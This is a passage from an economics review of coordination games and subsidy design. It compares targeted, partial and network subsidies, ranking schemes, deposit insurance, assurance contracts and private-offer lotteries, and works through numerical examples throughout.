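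That contrast depends largely on how they measure welfare. They count the subsidy as a gain to the recipient, and people who adopt in more states are more likely to collect it. A planner who treats the subsidy as a transfer would count only the gains from the additional adoption. For each unit of subsidy, these gains depend on the likelihood of states near the switching point and on the set's links per member, counting links within the set and to people who have already adopted. The core has 1.5 links per member and an outsider has 1, so if states near −1.5 and −1 are equally likely, this planner gains 50 per cent more by subsidizing the core.

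Leister and colleagues' results hold only for subsidies too small to change the coordination sets. The researchers know of no direct test of their predictions. They suggest an experiment: lowering the price of a new technology in steps and checking whether whole sets of people adopt it together.

The planner can also add links. If an outsider gains a link to a second core member, she joins the core's coordination set, and all five switch at −1.6. Using subsidies to lower the core's switching point from −1.5 to −1.6 would cost 0.4 and leave the outsider's switching point unchanged.

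### Large and small investors

In Sákovics and Steiner's model, an investor's size doesn't affect the choice of whom to subsidize if her weight, cost and benefit all grow in proportion, because her ratio w/b stays the same. Size does matter when one person's investment is large enough to affect the project's chances.

In the earlier capital-raising example, the firm pays least if it ranks the investor with 2 units of capital ahead of the one with 1. The larger investor's own capital partly protects her, because it gives the project a two-thirds chance of success even if the other investor doesn't invest.

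Halac, Kremer and Winter (2020), in *Raising Capital from Heterogeneous Investors*, give a condition under which larger investors should rank first. The return an investor requires is the safe return divided by the chance of success with the capital of everyone ranked up to and including her. The condition is that each additional unit of capital reduces this required return by less than the unit before. Most of the probability distributions that economists commonly use satisfy it.

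The ranking can reverse when the condition fails. Suppose the safe return is still 10 per cent, but the chance of success is 50 per cent with 1 unit of capital, 60 per cent with 2 units and 100 per cent with 3. If the larger investor ranks first, she needs a return of 16.7 per cent and the total cost is 0.43. If the smaller investor ranks first, he needs 20 per cent, but on half as much capital, so the total cost falls to 0.4.

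When the condition holds, the firm also prefers its investors to be unequal. In the original example, moving 0.4 units of capital from the smaller investor to the larger one reduces the firm's cost from 0.4 to 0.36. The larger investor's return falls from 15 to 12.5 per cent, because she can now insure herself even better. Halac and colleagues note that large investors in private equity funds get better terms than small ones. This is consistent with their theory, but large investors may just have more bargaining power.

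### Reconciling targeted and general subsidies

Heijmans sharply contrasts his partial subsidies with Sákovics and Steiner's targeted ones, and attributes the difference to what the planner knows. In their model, investing together is always efficient, but his planner makes her offer before she knows whether investment is worthwhile. He argues that this uncertainty calls for moderation. He also says the models' differences make them hard to compare directly.

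A two-person version of his game makes the comparison possible. Let D_i be what participant i gains from the other's investment, and let w_i(0) be her spillover when nobody else invests. As the signal errors vanish, both participants switch close to some state X. If participant i thinks the other will invest with probability p_i, she is indifferent at X when

p_i = (c_i − s_i − X − w_i(0))/D_i.

The two probabilities must add up to 1, as in any two-person global game. The planner can therefore bring the critical state to X with any pair of subsidies for which the two values of p_i lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Heijmans's formula gives the pair for which both values are one-half.

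The other pairs may be cheaper. Suppose investing costs each participant 10, a lone investor gets no spillover, and each gains from the other's investment, participant 1 by 12 and participant 2 by 16. Without subsidies, the critical state is about 3.1. All of the following payments lower it to 0:

| Scheme | Payment to participant 1 | Payment to participant 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heijmans's formula | 4 | 2 | 6 |
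| Pay only participant 1 | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Pay only participant 2 | 0 | 7.33 | 7.33 |
| Pay participant 1 in full and charge participant 2 | 10 | −6 | 4 |

The cheapest schemes in Heijmans's game favour participant 1, who gains less from the other's investment. Sákovics and Steiner derive the same rule for two investors in a joint project, where D_i is the benefit of success.

Heijmans's explanation can't account for the difference between these schemes, because the planner is equally unsure about x in all of them. As the errors vanish, each scheme leads both participants to invest when x is above 0 and stay out when it is below, so none carries a greater risk of encouraging investment that turns out to be inefficient. The planner's uncertainty is a good reason to choose X carefully, but it doesn't determine how to divide the money once X is chosen.

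Heijmans gets a unique answer because he requires both participants to switch at exactly the same signal. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the planner pays only participant 1, participant 1 switches at about −0.02 and participant 2 at about 0.025, so by Heijmans's definition this scheme implements a different equilibrium. As the errors shrink to zero, the gap between the switching points does too, but the planner still saves 0.5.

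The same requirement produces general subsidies in Sákovics and Steiner's model. Suppose the planner wants a critical state of 0.3 in the earlier example with two groups, whose signal errors have the same distribution. If both groups must switch at exactly the same signal, each participant who receives that signal puts the chance of success at 0.3. The planner must then pay each low-benefit participant 0.625 and each high-benefit participant 0.25, for a total of 0.4375. Without the requirement, she can pay only the low-benefit group, at 0.75 each, for a total of 0.375.

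The recommendations are also less extreme than they sound. Sákovics and Steiner's planner doesn't pay anyone's full cost in that case, or when she lowers the critical state from 0.6 to 0.5. She does so only when her target requires all of the reduction in the critical state that she can get by subsidizing the low-benefit group.

How much a planner saves by targeting depends on how much the participants' gains from each other differ. In the two-person game, moving away from equal probabilities saves (p_2 − 1/2) × (D_2 − D_1). If the gains are equal, she saves nothing, which is why schemes that divided the money differently among the four identical firms all cost 16 when the planner could charge investors. If the gains differ only slightly, she can pay everyone by Heijmans's formula at little extra cost and doesn't have to justify leaving someone out. If they differ greatly, the formula becomes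 expensive, but targeting requires reliable estimates of who gains least, and, as with a ranking scheme, she can't get these simply by asking the participants.

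## Setting the size and timing when the best outcome is uncertain

Heijmans calculates the subsidy for any critical state X but leaves the choice of X to the planner. He mentions two aims she might have, both taken from Leister and colleagues' work on networks: maximizing expected welfare, or using a fixed budget to make it as likely as possible that everyone invests. The two aims lead to similar policies when the budget is small but conflict when it is large.

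### Choosing the critical state

Without a subsidy, the four firms switch to investing at x = 4. Each unit of subsidy paid to every firm lowers that point by one, so a subsidy of 6 each lowers it to −2. This is the efficient point because each firm earns x + 2 before the subsidy when all four invest.

A subsidy of 8 per firm brings the switching point to −4, so all four firms invest at x = −3. Each loses 1 before the subsidy and ends up with 7 after it, but the planner has paid 32 to make the firms 28 better off in total. If she had taxed each firm 8 to fund the subsidy, each would be 1 worse off than if nobody had invested.

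A planner who only wants to make investment more likely has no reason to stop at −2. She can reach −2 with a budget of 24, and if she has a budget of 32, she will go on to −4.

A planner who maximizes welfare must also consider the cost of raising the money. Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between −16 and 16, the firms' signals are almost exact, and each unit of subsidy costs society an extra 0.1 in tax distortions.

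| Subsidy per firm | Switching point | Average gain in the firms' total profit, before subsidies | Average total payment | Average gain after the cost of raising the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 3.5 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.00 | 8.0 | 1.20 |
| 6 | −2 | 2.25 | 13.5 | 0.90 |
| 8 | −4 | 2.00 | 20.0 | 0 |

If raising money were free, the best subsidy would be 6. With a cost of 0.1 per unit raised, the best subsidy is 4. The planner commits before she knows x, so she also pays when conditions are good enough for the firms to invest unaided. With a subsidy of 4, she pays 8 on average, and 6 of that goes to firms when x is above 4, where they would invest anyway.

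The efficient point of −2 counts only the firms' own profits. If each investment were also worth 1 to customers, the efficient point would be −3, and the planner could justify a subsidy of 7 before allowing for the cost of funds.

### Subsidies that are too large

Heijmans proves a general version of this result for identical participants. The largest subsidy that does not cause inefficient investment is

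s* = w(N − 1) − [w(0) + w(1) + … + w(N − 1)]/N,

which is a participant's spillover when everyone invests, minus her average spillover. For the four firms it is 12 − 6 = 6. If the planner pays more, and the signal errors are small, participants almost always invest together in some states where they would do better to stay out together. Heijmans calls this a policy-induced coordination failure.

The cost of investing does not appear in the formula because a higher cost raises the switching point and the efficient point equally, so the gap the subsidy has to close stays the same. The limit depends on how the spillover grows with the number of fellow investors. If a firm gained 12 from having three fellow investors but nothing from one or two, its average spillover would be 3 and the limit would be 9. If a single fellow investor provided the full 12, the average would be 9 and the limit would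 be 3.

Most of the literature rules out this danger by assumption. Segal, Winter, Bernstein and Winter, and Sákovics and Steiner study problems in which the planner knows beforehand that the outcome she is paying for is the better one. In these models, a planner who pays too much wastes money but cannot bring about the wrong outcome. Heijmans names one notable exception, a 1991 article by Robin Cowan on choosing between technologies of unknown merit.

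Heijmans's result supports an upper limit on the subsidy, but it doesn't show that paying too little is safer than paying too much. In the table, subsidies of 4 and 8 are equally far from the efficient point and produce the same average gain of 2 before the cost of funds, so the case for staying below the limit comes from that cost.

The planner may also misjudge the limit. Suppose she pays 6 because she believes each investor adds 4 to every other investor's profit, when the true figure is 3. The efficient point is then 1 and the right subsidy is 4.5, but her payment moves the switching point to −0.5. If the true figure is 5, the efficient point is −5, and her payment moves the switching point only to −3.5. A planner who relies on a promoter's estimate of the network effects, which is probably too high, is therefore likely to pay too much.

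### Reactors and pesticides

Heijmans gives two examples of policymakers who faced this uncertainty and chose wrongly. The first is nuclear power, where light water reactors, which use ordinary water, dominate. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes this largely to their early adoption and heavy development. Cowan uses the case to illustrate a theory that when technologies become more valuable as more people adopt them, one will come to dominate the market, and it may not be the best. Heijmans traces light water's lead to Captain Hyman Rickover of the US Navy, who preferred it. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* accepts Cowan's account. Gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, but factors largely outside the technology decided the outcome.

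The second history, *Sprayed to Death* (Cowan and Gunby, 1996), uses the same theory to explain why farmers still rely mainly on chemicals to control pests. The main alternative is integrated pest management, which combines the pests' natural enemies and other methods with limited spraying. Heijmans blames policies of the 1930s and 1940s for chemicals' dominance.

Heijmans states the case more strongly than Cowan does. Heijmans writes of "compelling evidence" that two rival reactor types are economically and technologically superior, while Cowan writes in the summary that light water "is considered inferior". Cowan and Gunby likewise refer to "many claims" that chemical control is the worse method. The histories explain well how a head start can decide a contest, but they are weaker evidence that the losing technology would have done better, because nobody can observe how it would have performed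 after decades of the same investment.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), however, argue in *Path Dependence* that claims of lock-in to inferior products in private markets have no empirical support. They discuss an example by Brian Arthur in which technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10 and technology B gives 4, but after 100 adoptions A gives 20 and B gives 34. Each newcomer chooses A, and everyone ends up worse off than with B. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that an owner of B would cut its price for early adopters, in effect subsidizing them as a planner would, and recover the money later.

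This reply is weaker for reactors and pesticides because governments shaped both choices. Liebowitz and Margolis do not discuss these cases, and they concede that less is known outside markets. They also distinguish a choice that people regret later from one that was a mistake given what people could have known, an argument that applies more directly here. Heijmans himself says that policymakers did not know integrated pest management was better when they first had to choose, so by this standard they made no avoidable error. A blog post, *path dependence* (2011), finds it plausible that reactors designed for submarines got a head start in power generation, but here too it asks whether the choice was really a bad one.

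*Path dependence and implementation strategies for integrated pest management* (2000) gives another explanation for the dominance of pesticides. Chemical companies sell pesticides as private goods and promote them heavily. Integrated pest management is closer to a public good, so no company has as much reason to promote it.

The reactor and pesticide histories don't closely match Heijmans's theorem. His firms decide once whether to invest, and the harm comes from investing in a bad state. The histories are about rival technologies and how hard it is to leave one after adopting it. They suggest that the effects of overpaying may outlast the subsidy, a further harm that his model omits.

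### When the offer gives away what the planner knows

A planner could avoid overpaying by waiting until she knows x, but participants may then learn something from her offer. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) studies a policymaker who defends a status quo, such as a fixed exchange rate, against many small speculators. She learns the strength of the status quo, θ, and then sets r, the cost of attacking it, for instance by raising interest rates. The speculators see r and their own noisy signals of θ, and decide whether to attack. The status quo falls if the share of speculators who attack is larger than θ. An attacker gains 1 − r if it falls and loses r if it survives.

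If the policymaker had to fix r before learning θ, there would be only one equilibrium, in which the status quo falls when θ is below 1 − r. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 would save the status quo for every θ between 0.4 and 0.5.

This changes when she sets r after learning θ. Suppose r is 0.5 unless she raises it, and raising it costs her 2(r − 0.5). A very weak policymaker will not pay, because the status quo is worth less to her than the defence costs. A very strong one has no need to, because few speculators will attack anyway. Speculators who see r rise can therefore infer that θ is somewhere in the middle, where the outcome depends on how many of them attack. Several expectations about what the others will do can then fulfil themselves:

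| How speculators respond to r | What the policymaker does | The status quo falls when θ is below |
|---|---|---|
| They ignore it | She never raises r | 0.5 |
| They all hold back if r reaches 0.7 | She pays 0.4 to raise r to 0.7 for some middle values of θ | 0.4 |
| They all hold back if r reaches 0.6 | She pays 0.2 to raise r to 0.6 for some middle values of θ | 0.2 |

In the last case, if the signal errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, she raises r when θ is between 0.20 and about 0.37. At higher values of θ, the attack she would face without a defence would reduce her payoff by less than 0.2.

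Angeletos and colleagues call this a policy trap, because the speculators' expectations determine the policymaker's best policy as well as the outcome. The trap requires both signalling and coordination. If she faced a single large speculator, or if her choice conveyed no information, only one outcome would remain as the signal errors vanish. Several equilibria can survive even if each speculator sees r with a small private error. The trap also does not require r to affect the speculators' payoffs, since they could respond in the same way if the policymaker destroyed some of her own money.

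The same problem can arise with the four firms. Suppose the planner learns x and offers 4 to each firm only when x is between 0 and 4, where she expects the money to affect investment. Firms that know her rule can infer from the offer that x is at most 4. A subsidy of 4 eliminates "none invest" only if firms think x might be above 6, so "none invest" is an equilibrium again whenever she makes the offer. If she had promised 4 to each firm before learning x, all four would have invested when x was in that range.

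The planner pays nothing if no firm takes up her subsidy, whereas a policymaker defending a currency pays for high interest rates even if speculators ignore them. The planner can also avoid the problem by ranking the firms, as long as she adds a small margin for their remaining doubt about x.

### Commitment, waiting and moving in stages

Later work shows that a planner who keeps her freedom to act can still partly predict the outcome. In *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria*, Angeletos and Pavan (2013) find results that hold in every equilibrium of a more general version of the currency game. Weaker policymakers are more likely to lose the status quo, and only those of middling strength intervene. As the speculators' information improves, the probability of intervention shrinks towards zero.

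They also find that a policymaker who commits before learning θ can guarantee a single equilibrium but may not want to. Weak policymakers are always better off with the option to intervene. In the example above, a policymaker with θ = 0.3 is certain to lose the status quo if she has committed to r = 0.5. If she can instead raise r to 0.6, she keeps the status quo as long as speculators hold back at that level. Commitment is therefore attractive only to a policymaker who expects to be strong.

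A policymaker's strength also affects how forcefully she should intervene. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (2025) compares equilibria with different levels of intervention and finds that, when speculators' signals are noisy enough, more aggressive intervention hurts a weak policymaker and helps a strong one.

Signalling does not always restore multiple equilibria. In *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games* (2022), an informed leader moves first and the others see what she does. The game that follows her move may have several equilibria, but the whole game has only one in which everyone follows a switching-point rule. The result differs from the currency game plausibly because the leader invests in all sufficiently good states, so her investment is good news, whereas the policymaker intervenes only in middling states, so her action is ambiguous. A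 planner who knows more than the firms may therefore do better to persuade a well-informed firm to invest publicly than to announce a subsidy herself.

Staging the investments can even make a subsidy unnecessary. Suppose everyone knows that x = 0, and the four firms must decide publicly, one after another, and cannot postpone or reverse their decisions. Firm 4 will invest if the other three have, because it then earns 2. Firm 3 can foresee this and will invest if the first two have, and the same reasoning leads Firms 1 and 2 to invest. If firms may wait, however, each has a reason to let the others go first.

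Looser forms of staging can make the outcome less certain. *Observing Actions in Global Games* (2021) finds that several equilibria return when players get sufficiently precise private information about one another's actions. In *Information Dynamics and Equilibrium Multiplicity in Global Games of Regime Change*, Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan find that letting people learn and act over many periods can also produce several equilibria where a one-off decision would produce only one. A planner who publishes running totals or lets firms reconsider each month can't assume that results for a single simultaneous decision still apply.

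*Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) studies a planner who stays silent while people take the action she wants and releases information only if they begin to lose faith. This policy makes the outcome she wants the only equilibrium, and it doesn't depend on commitment because she never has a reason to abandon it. But she uses information instead of money, so the result doesn't show that a subsidy held in reserve would work as well.

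Waiting is most attractive when the firms will learn x too, because they then learn nothing new from the planner's offer. Making an offer is risky when she has learned more than the firms and they know it. Suppose x is spread evenly between −16 and 16 and becomes public before the firms decide. If she then ranks the firms and pays only what that value of x requires, all four invest whenever x is above −2, and she pays 3.5 on average. Promising each firm 6 in advance achieves the same result but costs 13.5 on average. Waiting saves money because she pays less as x rises and nothing when x is above 10.

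### Signs of the wrong size or the wrong moment

High participation may be the result of a subsidy that is too large, since at 8 each the firms invest and make money even at x = −3. The planner should compare each firm's profit with the subsidy it receives. If all four have invested and each earns less than its subsidy, investment is destroying value, and there are no more firms whose participation could fix it. Only benefits to outsiders could justify continuing. Profits well above the subsidy may also indicate overspending, because the firms might have invested without it.

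An offer that nobody accepts is harder to interpret. With a subsidy of 4, no firm invests at x = −1 or x = −3, but the subsidy is too small only at x = −1. The planner can tell the two cases apart by finding out whether a firm would invest without a subsidy if it were sure the other three would invest. It would earn 1 at x = −1 and lose 1 at x = −3. If only some firms invest and they lose money, but all would profit if the rest joined, the subsidy is probably too small to coordinate them.

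If firms' forecasts of x fall after the announcement, the subsidy was badly timed. Firms are treating the offer as bad news, and a larger offer may alarm them further. The planner can check for this by collecting forecasts before and after she announces the scheme. Firms may also delay an investment they expect to be profitable because they think she will raise the subsidy later. Each improvement in the terms then gives them another reason to wait, so she would do better to set a closing date and keep to it.

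## Choosing what the payment depends on and who sees the offer

The direct subsidies discussed so far go to every firm that invests, however many others do. The planner therefore pays most when her scheme succeeds. At x = 0, equal subsidies of 4 cost her 16 if all four firms invest and nothing if none does. If she can make each firm's payment depend on what the others do, she can instead pay an investing firm only when too few others invest.

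### A promise that costs nothing when it works

At x = 0, an investing firm loses 10 if no other firm invests, 6 if one does and 2 if two do. If the planner promises to pay exactly these amounts, investing is safe, but a firm that expects the others to stay out gets 0 whether or not it invests, so "none invest" is still an equilibrium. To make investing strictly better in every case, she must promise more than the loss in each of these three cases. She doesn't need to promise anything for the case in which all four firms invest.

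| Other firms investing | Payoff without a promise | Loss plus 1 | Resulting payoff | Network subsidy | Resulting payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 11 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| 1 | −6 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A firm that stays out gets 0, so under either promise it invests regardless of what it believes the others will do. All four firms invest and the planner pays nothing, whereas an unconditional subsidy that made investing dominant would cost her 40. The promised payments fall as more firms invest, unlike the Pigouvian schedule of 4n, which rises.

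The "network subsidy" in the table comes from *The Global Climate Game* (Heijmans, 2022). It raises each investor's spillover to what it would be if everyone invested, so a firm with n fellow investors receives 12 − 4n. An investor then earns x + 2 whatever the others do. Each firm therefore invests when x is above −2 and stays out when x is below, which is efficient for the firms. The planner can offer this subsidy without knowing x.

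An open-ended promise to make up any loss would be riskier. Suppose the planner promises to cover a firm's actual loss, plus 1, whenever fewer than three others invest. If x is −3, three firms invest, and each loses 5 and collects 6. The fourth stays out because, if it joined, the payments would stop and it would lose 1. The planner pays a total of 18 for investments that should not have happened.

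A network subsidy saves the planner a lot when she has to commit before she knows x. If x is uniformly distributed between −16 and 16, promising each firm 6 in advance makes them switch at the efficient point, x = −2, but costs 13.5 on average. The network subsidy achieves the same result for almost nothing if the firms' signals are nearly exact, because she pays only when x is so close to −2 that some firms see signals above −2 and others see signals below it. Since she pays so little, the cost of raising money, which earlier justified a smaller subsidy, hardly matters.

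She can even make a profit. At x = 0, she can charge each investor just under 2 on top of the network subsidy and investing is still dominant, so she collects almost 8, as much as a planner who could choose the equilibrium.

The network subsidy does not correct for benefits to outsiders. In Heijmans's application, renewable energy becomes cheaper as more people adopt it, and its adoption also reduces emissions, which benefits everyone. He therefore adds a carbon tax on fossil fuels, or an ordinary subsidy if voters won't accept a tax. If each firm's investment were also worth 1 to customers, the planner could add a flat subsidy of 1 per investment. The firms would then switch at −3, and she would pay 4 whenever all four invested.

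### Insurance, pledges and other versions

The best-known promise of this kind is deposit insurance, which Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig analysed in 1983. In their model, a bank is exposed to runs because it has tied up its money in long-term investments and cannot repay everyone at once. If the government guarantees the deposits, depositors who don't need their money have no reason to join a run, so no run occurs and the government doesn't have to pay. The government's power to tax makes the guarantee credible, whereas a private insurer would have to hold reserves.

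Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, prove a general result for an outsider who can promise payments but can't change the rules of a game or fine anyone. The minimum cost of bringing about a chosen outcome is the sum of what each player could gain by departing from it alone. Nobody can gain that way in a Nash equilibrium, so the outsider can bring one about for free. For the four firms, "all invest" costs nothing at x = 0. At x = −3, each firm would gain 1 by withdrawing, so the same outcome costs 4.

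The theorem uses weak dominance, in which one action is never worse than another and is sometimes better. By this standard, promises of exactly 10, 6 and 2 are enough. A planner who wants "all invest" to be the only equilibrium has to promise slightly more.

The method also works when participants want to avoid making the same choice. In one of Monderer and Tennenholtz's examples, two people choose between a fast service, worth 6 to a sole user, and a slow one, worth 4. If both choose the same service, each gets half its value. An outsider promises the first person 10 if both choose the fast service, and the second person 10 if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other does, the first person now prefers the fast service and the second prefers the slow one. They therefore choose different services, and the outsider pays nothing.

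Monderer and Tennenholtz show that free implementation is impossible in general when players have private information. Heijmans's scheme avoids this problem because x changes a firm's profit by the same amount no matter how many other firms invest, so the planner can calculate the top-up without knowing x.

Employers, by contrast, usually have to pay for work even when everyone does it. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* describes a scheme that Dmitry Novikov and Tsvetkov published in 2000. The employer pays each worker who follows the plan her actual cost, given what the others did, plus a small bonus, and pays nothing to anyone who departs from it.

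Suppose a task costs each of four workers 10 if she works alone, 8 if one colleague also works, 6 if two do and 4 if all three do. If the employer pays each worker her actual cost plus a bonus of 0.1, working is dominant, so all four work and the employer pays 4.1 each, or 16.4 in total. A flat payment of 4.1 would cost the same if everyone worked, but nobody working would also be an equilibrium, because a lone worker would lose 5.9.

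Alexander Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract, proposed in 1998, asks people to pledge before anyone spends money. Suppose a street light costs 40 and is worth 12 to each of four neighbours. Under an ordinary assurance contract, each pledges 10 and pays only if all four pledge. Pledging is safe, but a neighbour who expects someone else to refuse has nothing to gain from it, so the scheme may still fail. Under Tabarrok's contract, the organiser also promises that if the scheme fails, everyone who pledged will receive a small payment, say 1. A neighbour who pledges then gains 1 if anyone else refuses and 2 if nobody does, while refusing would leave her with 0 either way.

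The organiser can owe at most 3, because nobody needs compensation for money already spent. The four firms could use the same method by signing commitments to invest only if all of them sign. The contract works less well when the project doesn't need everyone. If three contributors were enough for the street light, a neighbour who knew the other three had pledged would be better off letting them pay.

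### What these promises require

The planner must be able to see what every participant does, including those who don't claim a payment. Suppose all four firms invest at x = 0 but one hides its investment. Under the network subsidy, the other three can claim 4 each and share the 12 with the fourth.

The firms must also believe she can pay. The network subsidy would cost her 12 if one firm invested, 16 if two did and 12 if three did, so she needs access to 16 even though she expects to spend nothing. If the firms think she will keep her word with probability q, a lone investor expects a payoff of 12q − 10. This is negative if q is below five-sixths, which makes "None invest" an equilibrium again. Heijmans proposes a self-financing version that uses taxes, but a planner such as a mall developer can't levy them.

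Collusion is a danger mainly when the promise is too generous. With four firms at x = 0, a promise to cover losses plus a bonus of 3 would give three investors 9 in total if the fourth stayed out, more than the 8 that all four earn by investing together. The three could pay the fourth to stay out, and the planner would owe 15. The bonus must be less than 8/3 to prevent this. The network subsidy is safe from collusion if the planner can see every investment, because each investor gets 2 whatever the others do and the group earns the most when all invest.

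This agrees with a result by Goubko that the survey reports. Under the Novikov–Tsvetkov scheme, following the plan is the best choice for every coalition as well as for every individual, even if members can pay one another. But if the employer sees only total output, a coalition can rearrange the work among its members without the employer noticing.

Finally, the planner needs a good estimate of the spillovers. If she thought each fellow investor was worth 3 instead of 4, she would promise 9, 6 and 3. A lone investor would then lose 1 at x = 0, so the planner would need to add a margin of more than 1 to eliminate the bad equilibrium.

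### Moral hazard and voluntary insurance

Promises to cover losses create moral hazard, because people who are insured against failure have less reason to prevent it. The problem is weaker for the network subsidy, which depends on how many others invest, so a firm that manages its own project badly still bears the loss. Often, however, the planner sees only that a bank or project has failed and has to base the payment on that.

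*Intervention with Screening in Panic-Based Runs* (Shen and Zou, 2024) proposes a programme that attracts only investors who are close to indifferent. An earlier version, *Intervention with Screening in Global Games* (Shen and Zou, 2018), sets out the method in a model like Sákovics and Steiner's, where a project succeeds if enough people invest, and the number needed depends on the state θ. Anyone who invests may take an immediate subsidy in exchange for paying a tax if the project succeeds.

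In the numerical example, investing costs 1 and success is worth 1.25, so without help the project succeeds only when the state θ is above 0.8. A guarantee that pays investors 0.9375 if the project fails would lower this critical state to 0.2. A voluntary programme with a subsidy of 0.97 and a tax of 1.1 would lower it by the same amount.

An investor who puts the chance of success at p gains 0.97 − 1.1p by joining the programme, so she joins only if p is below about 0.88. With the programme's help, investing is worthwhile if p is at least 0.03/0.15 = 0.2. People with p between 0.2 and about 0.88 therefore invest and join, those with a higher p invest without joining, and those with a lower p stay out.

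The programme changes the decisions of far more investors than it pays. When hesitant investors join, everyone else can expect more investment, which persuades some even more hesitant investors to invest. Many of those who first found the offer attractive become confident enough to invest without it. As the signal errors shrink, the share of investors who join approaches zero, and so does the expected cost.

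Shen and Zou then let investors choose how carefully to manage their projects. Suppose care costs 0.15 and carelessness halves a project's chance of success. Care raises an uninsured investor's expected return by 0.625, so she takes care. To bring the critical state close to 0, a guarantee must cover almost the whole investment cost of 1. Success is then worth only 0.25 more than failure, so care adds only 0.125, which is less than it costs, and every investor is careless.

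A voluntary programme with a subsidy just under 1 and a tax of 1.1 also makes its participants careless. But anyone more than about 98 per cent confident that conditions are good enough turns it down and takes care. When signals are very precise and θ is above the critical state, nearly everyone is that confident.

The planner also doesn't need to identify the right group to subsidize, as she would under Sákovics and Steiner's rule, because the right people choose the offer themselves. But she must observe who invests, which Shen and Zou say rules out using the programme against currency attacks. Unlike a network subsidy, the programme also depends on the global-games assumption that people don't know θ exactly. If everyone knew θ, a lone investor would still lose 0.03 in the numerical example, and "none invest" would remain an equilibrium for θ between 0 and 1.

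### Public and private offers

A firm offered a network subsidy needs to know only its own terms, because investing is its best choice whatever the other firms do. Making the offer public matters when a firm's best choice still depends on what the others do. The partial subsidy of 4, for instance, has to be public because most of its effect comes from the firms' responses to one another.

In *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, Halac and colleagues show that an employer who pays bonuses only for success, as in Winter's model, can save money by publishing the rules but keeping individual offers private. Publishing everything is therefore not always the best choice for a planner.

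Suppose the team has two workers, effort costs 1, and a worker who shirks still completes her task half the time. A worker's effort then adds 1/4 to the chance of success if the other shirks and 1/2 if the other works, so she needs a bonus of 4 in the first case and 2 in the second. With public offers, the employer must pay one worker 4 and the other 2, a total of 6.

A worker who thinks the other is equally likely to work or shirk expects her effort to add 3/8, so a bonus of 1/(3/8), or about 2.67, is enough. This is less than 3, the average of 4 and 2. The employer would therefore like both workers to hold this belief while making sure both actually work.

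She can do this with a lottery whose rules both workers know:

1. She secretly draws a whole number from 1 to m, each equally likely, and picks one worker at random as the leader.
2. She gives the leader that number and the other worker the next number up. Each worker learns only her own number.
3. She offers a bonus of 4 to a worker with the number 1, 2 to a worker with the number m + 1, and 2.67 to a worker with any other number. (Strictly, each bonus must be slightly higher.)

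A worker with the number 1 works whatever the other does. A worker with the number 2 knows the other is equally likely to have 1 or 3. She can count on a colleague with 1 to work, so a bonus of 2.67 is enough to make her work even if a colleague with 3 would shirk. The same reasoning applies to the number 3, and so on up to m + 1. Both workers always work, and the employer's expected cost is 5.33 + 0.67/m. With m = 1, the order is known and the cost is 6. With m = 10, the cost is 5.40 and nearly every bonus is 2.67.

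Halac and colleagues prove that, in the limit as the lottery grows, the best scheme gives identical workers the same bonus. Unequal treatment wastes money because reassurance reduces the bonus a worker needs most when the worker is pessimistic. The required bonus falls by 1.33 when a worker goes from being certain the other will shirk to thinking the odds are even, but by only 0.67 when the worker goes from even odds to being certain the other will work.

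Heijmans's formula also gives a bonus of 2.67 for this team. In his model, the uniform belief comes from small errors in what participants know about the state, whereas the employer creates it by hiding the order. The employer's method therefore works even when everyone knows the payoffs exactly, the case that was the partial subsidy's main weakness.

The planner could use the same lottery for the four firms at x = 0. A firm with the uniform belief would need just over 4, so the planner would pay slightly more than 16 on average, compared with 18 for a public ranking without taxes. Occasionally, a firm with the lowest number would receive more than 10.

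The best bonuses change smoothly as the workers' costs diverge. If effort costs the second worker 1.44, the best bonuses are about 2.93 for the first and 3.52 for the second. The higher-cost worker gets more money, but less for each unit of cost. The employer makes this worker more confident that the other ranks ahead of her, because lowering her bonus saves more. In this example, the ranking becomes certain only when one worker's cost is at least four times the other's.

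Halac and colleagues show that the saving disappears if workers can prove to each other what they have been offered, because the employer can then do no better than with public contracts. They suggest this as one reason why firms discourage employees from discussing pay. The model also complicates the case for pay transparency, since unequal pay for identical workers is optimal only when contracts are public. But transparency could expose employers who discriminate for other reasons.

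### Why private offers need public rules

The employer's lottery works only if the workers trust her to follow its rules. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, study private offers and find that divide and conquer cannot arise in equilibrium if the agents hold "passive beliefs". An agent with passive beliefs who gets an unexpected offer still assumes that the others got the offers she expected them to get.

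Suppose the four firms expect the planner to pay them 10, 6, 2 and 0 in private, and all intend to invest. She could then offer Firm 1 nothing. Firm 1 would still think the others had received their usual offers and would invest, so it would invest too and earn 2, and the planner would save 10. But the other firms can foresee this temptation, so they have no reason to believe that she has made investing safe for Firm 1, and the scheme depends on that belief.

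The others would see the cut only if offers were public, so a planner who wants to use private offers needs a way to bind herself, such as an auditor who checks the draw and the payments without revealing individual terms.

### Information instead of money

In the employer's lottery, she motivates workers with bonuses, but she can pay less because they are uncertain about their rank. *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2020) studies what a planner can achieve with information alone. The planner commits in advance to rules for sending signals about the state and assumes that participants will then play the equilibrium she likes least.

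Their main condition, sequential obedience, is a random version of divide and conquer. It requires a lottery over the order of participants such that each one, without knowing her place, is willing to invest even if only those before her do. They note that Halac and colleagues' result can be derived from this condition.

In the main example, investing costs one investor 7 and the other 8, and each gains 3 if both invest. The state is equally likely to be good or bad, and a good state adds 9 to the return on investing. If the investors learn the state, both invest when it is good and neither does when it is bad, so on average one of them invests.

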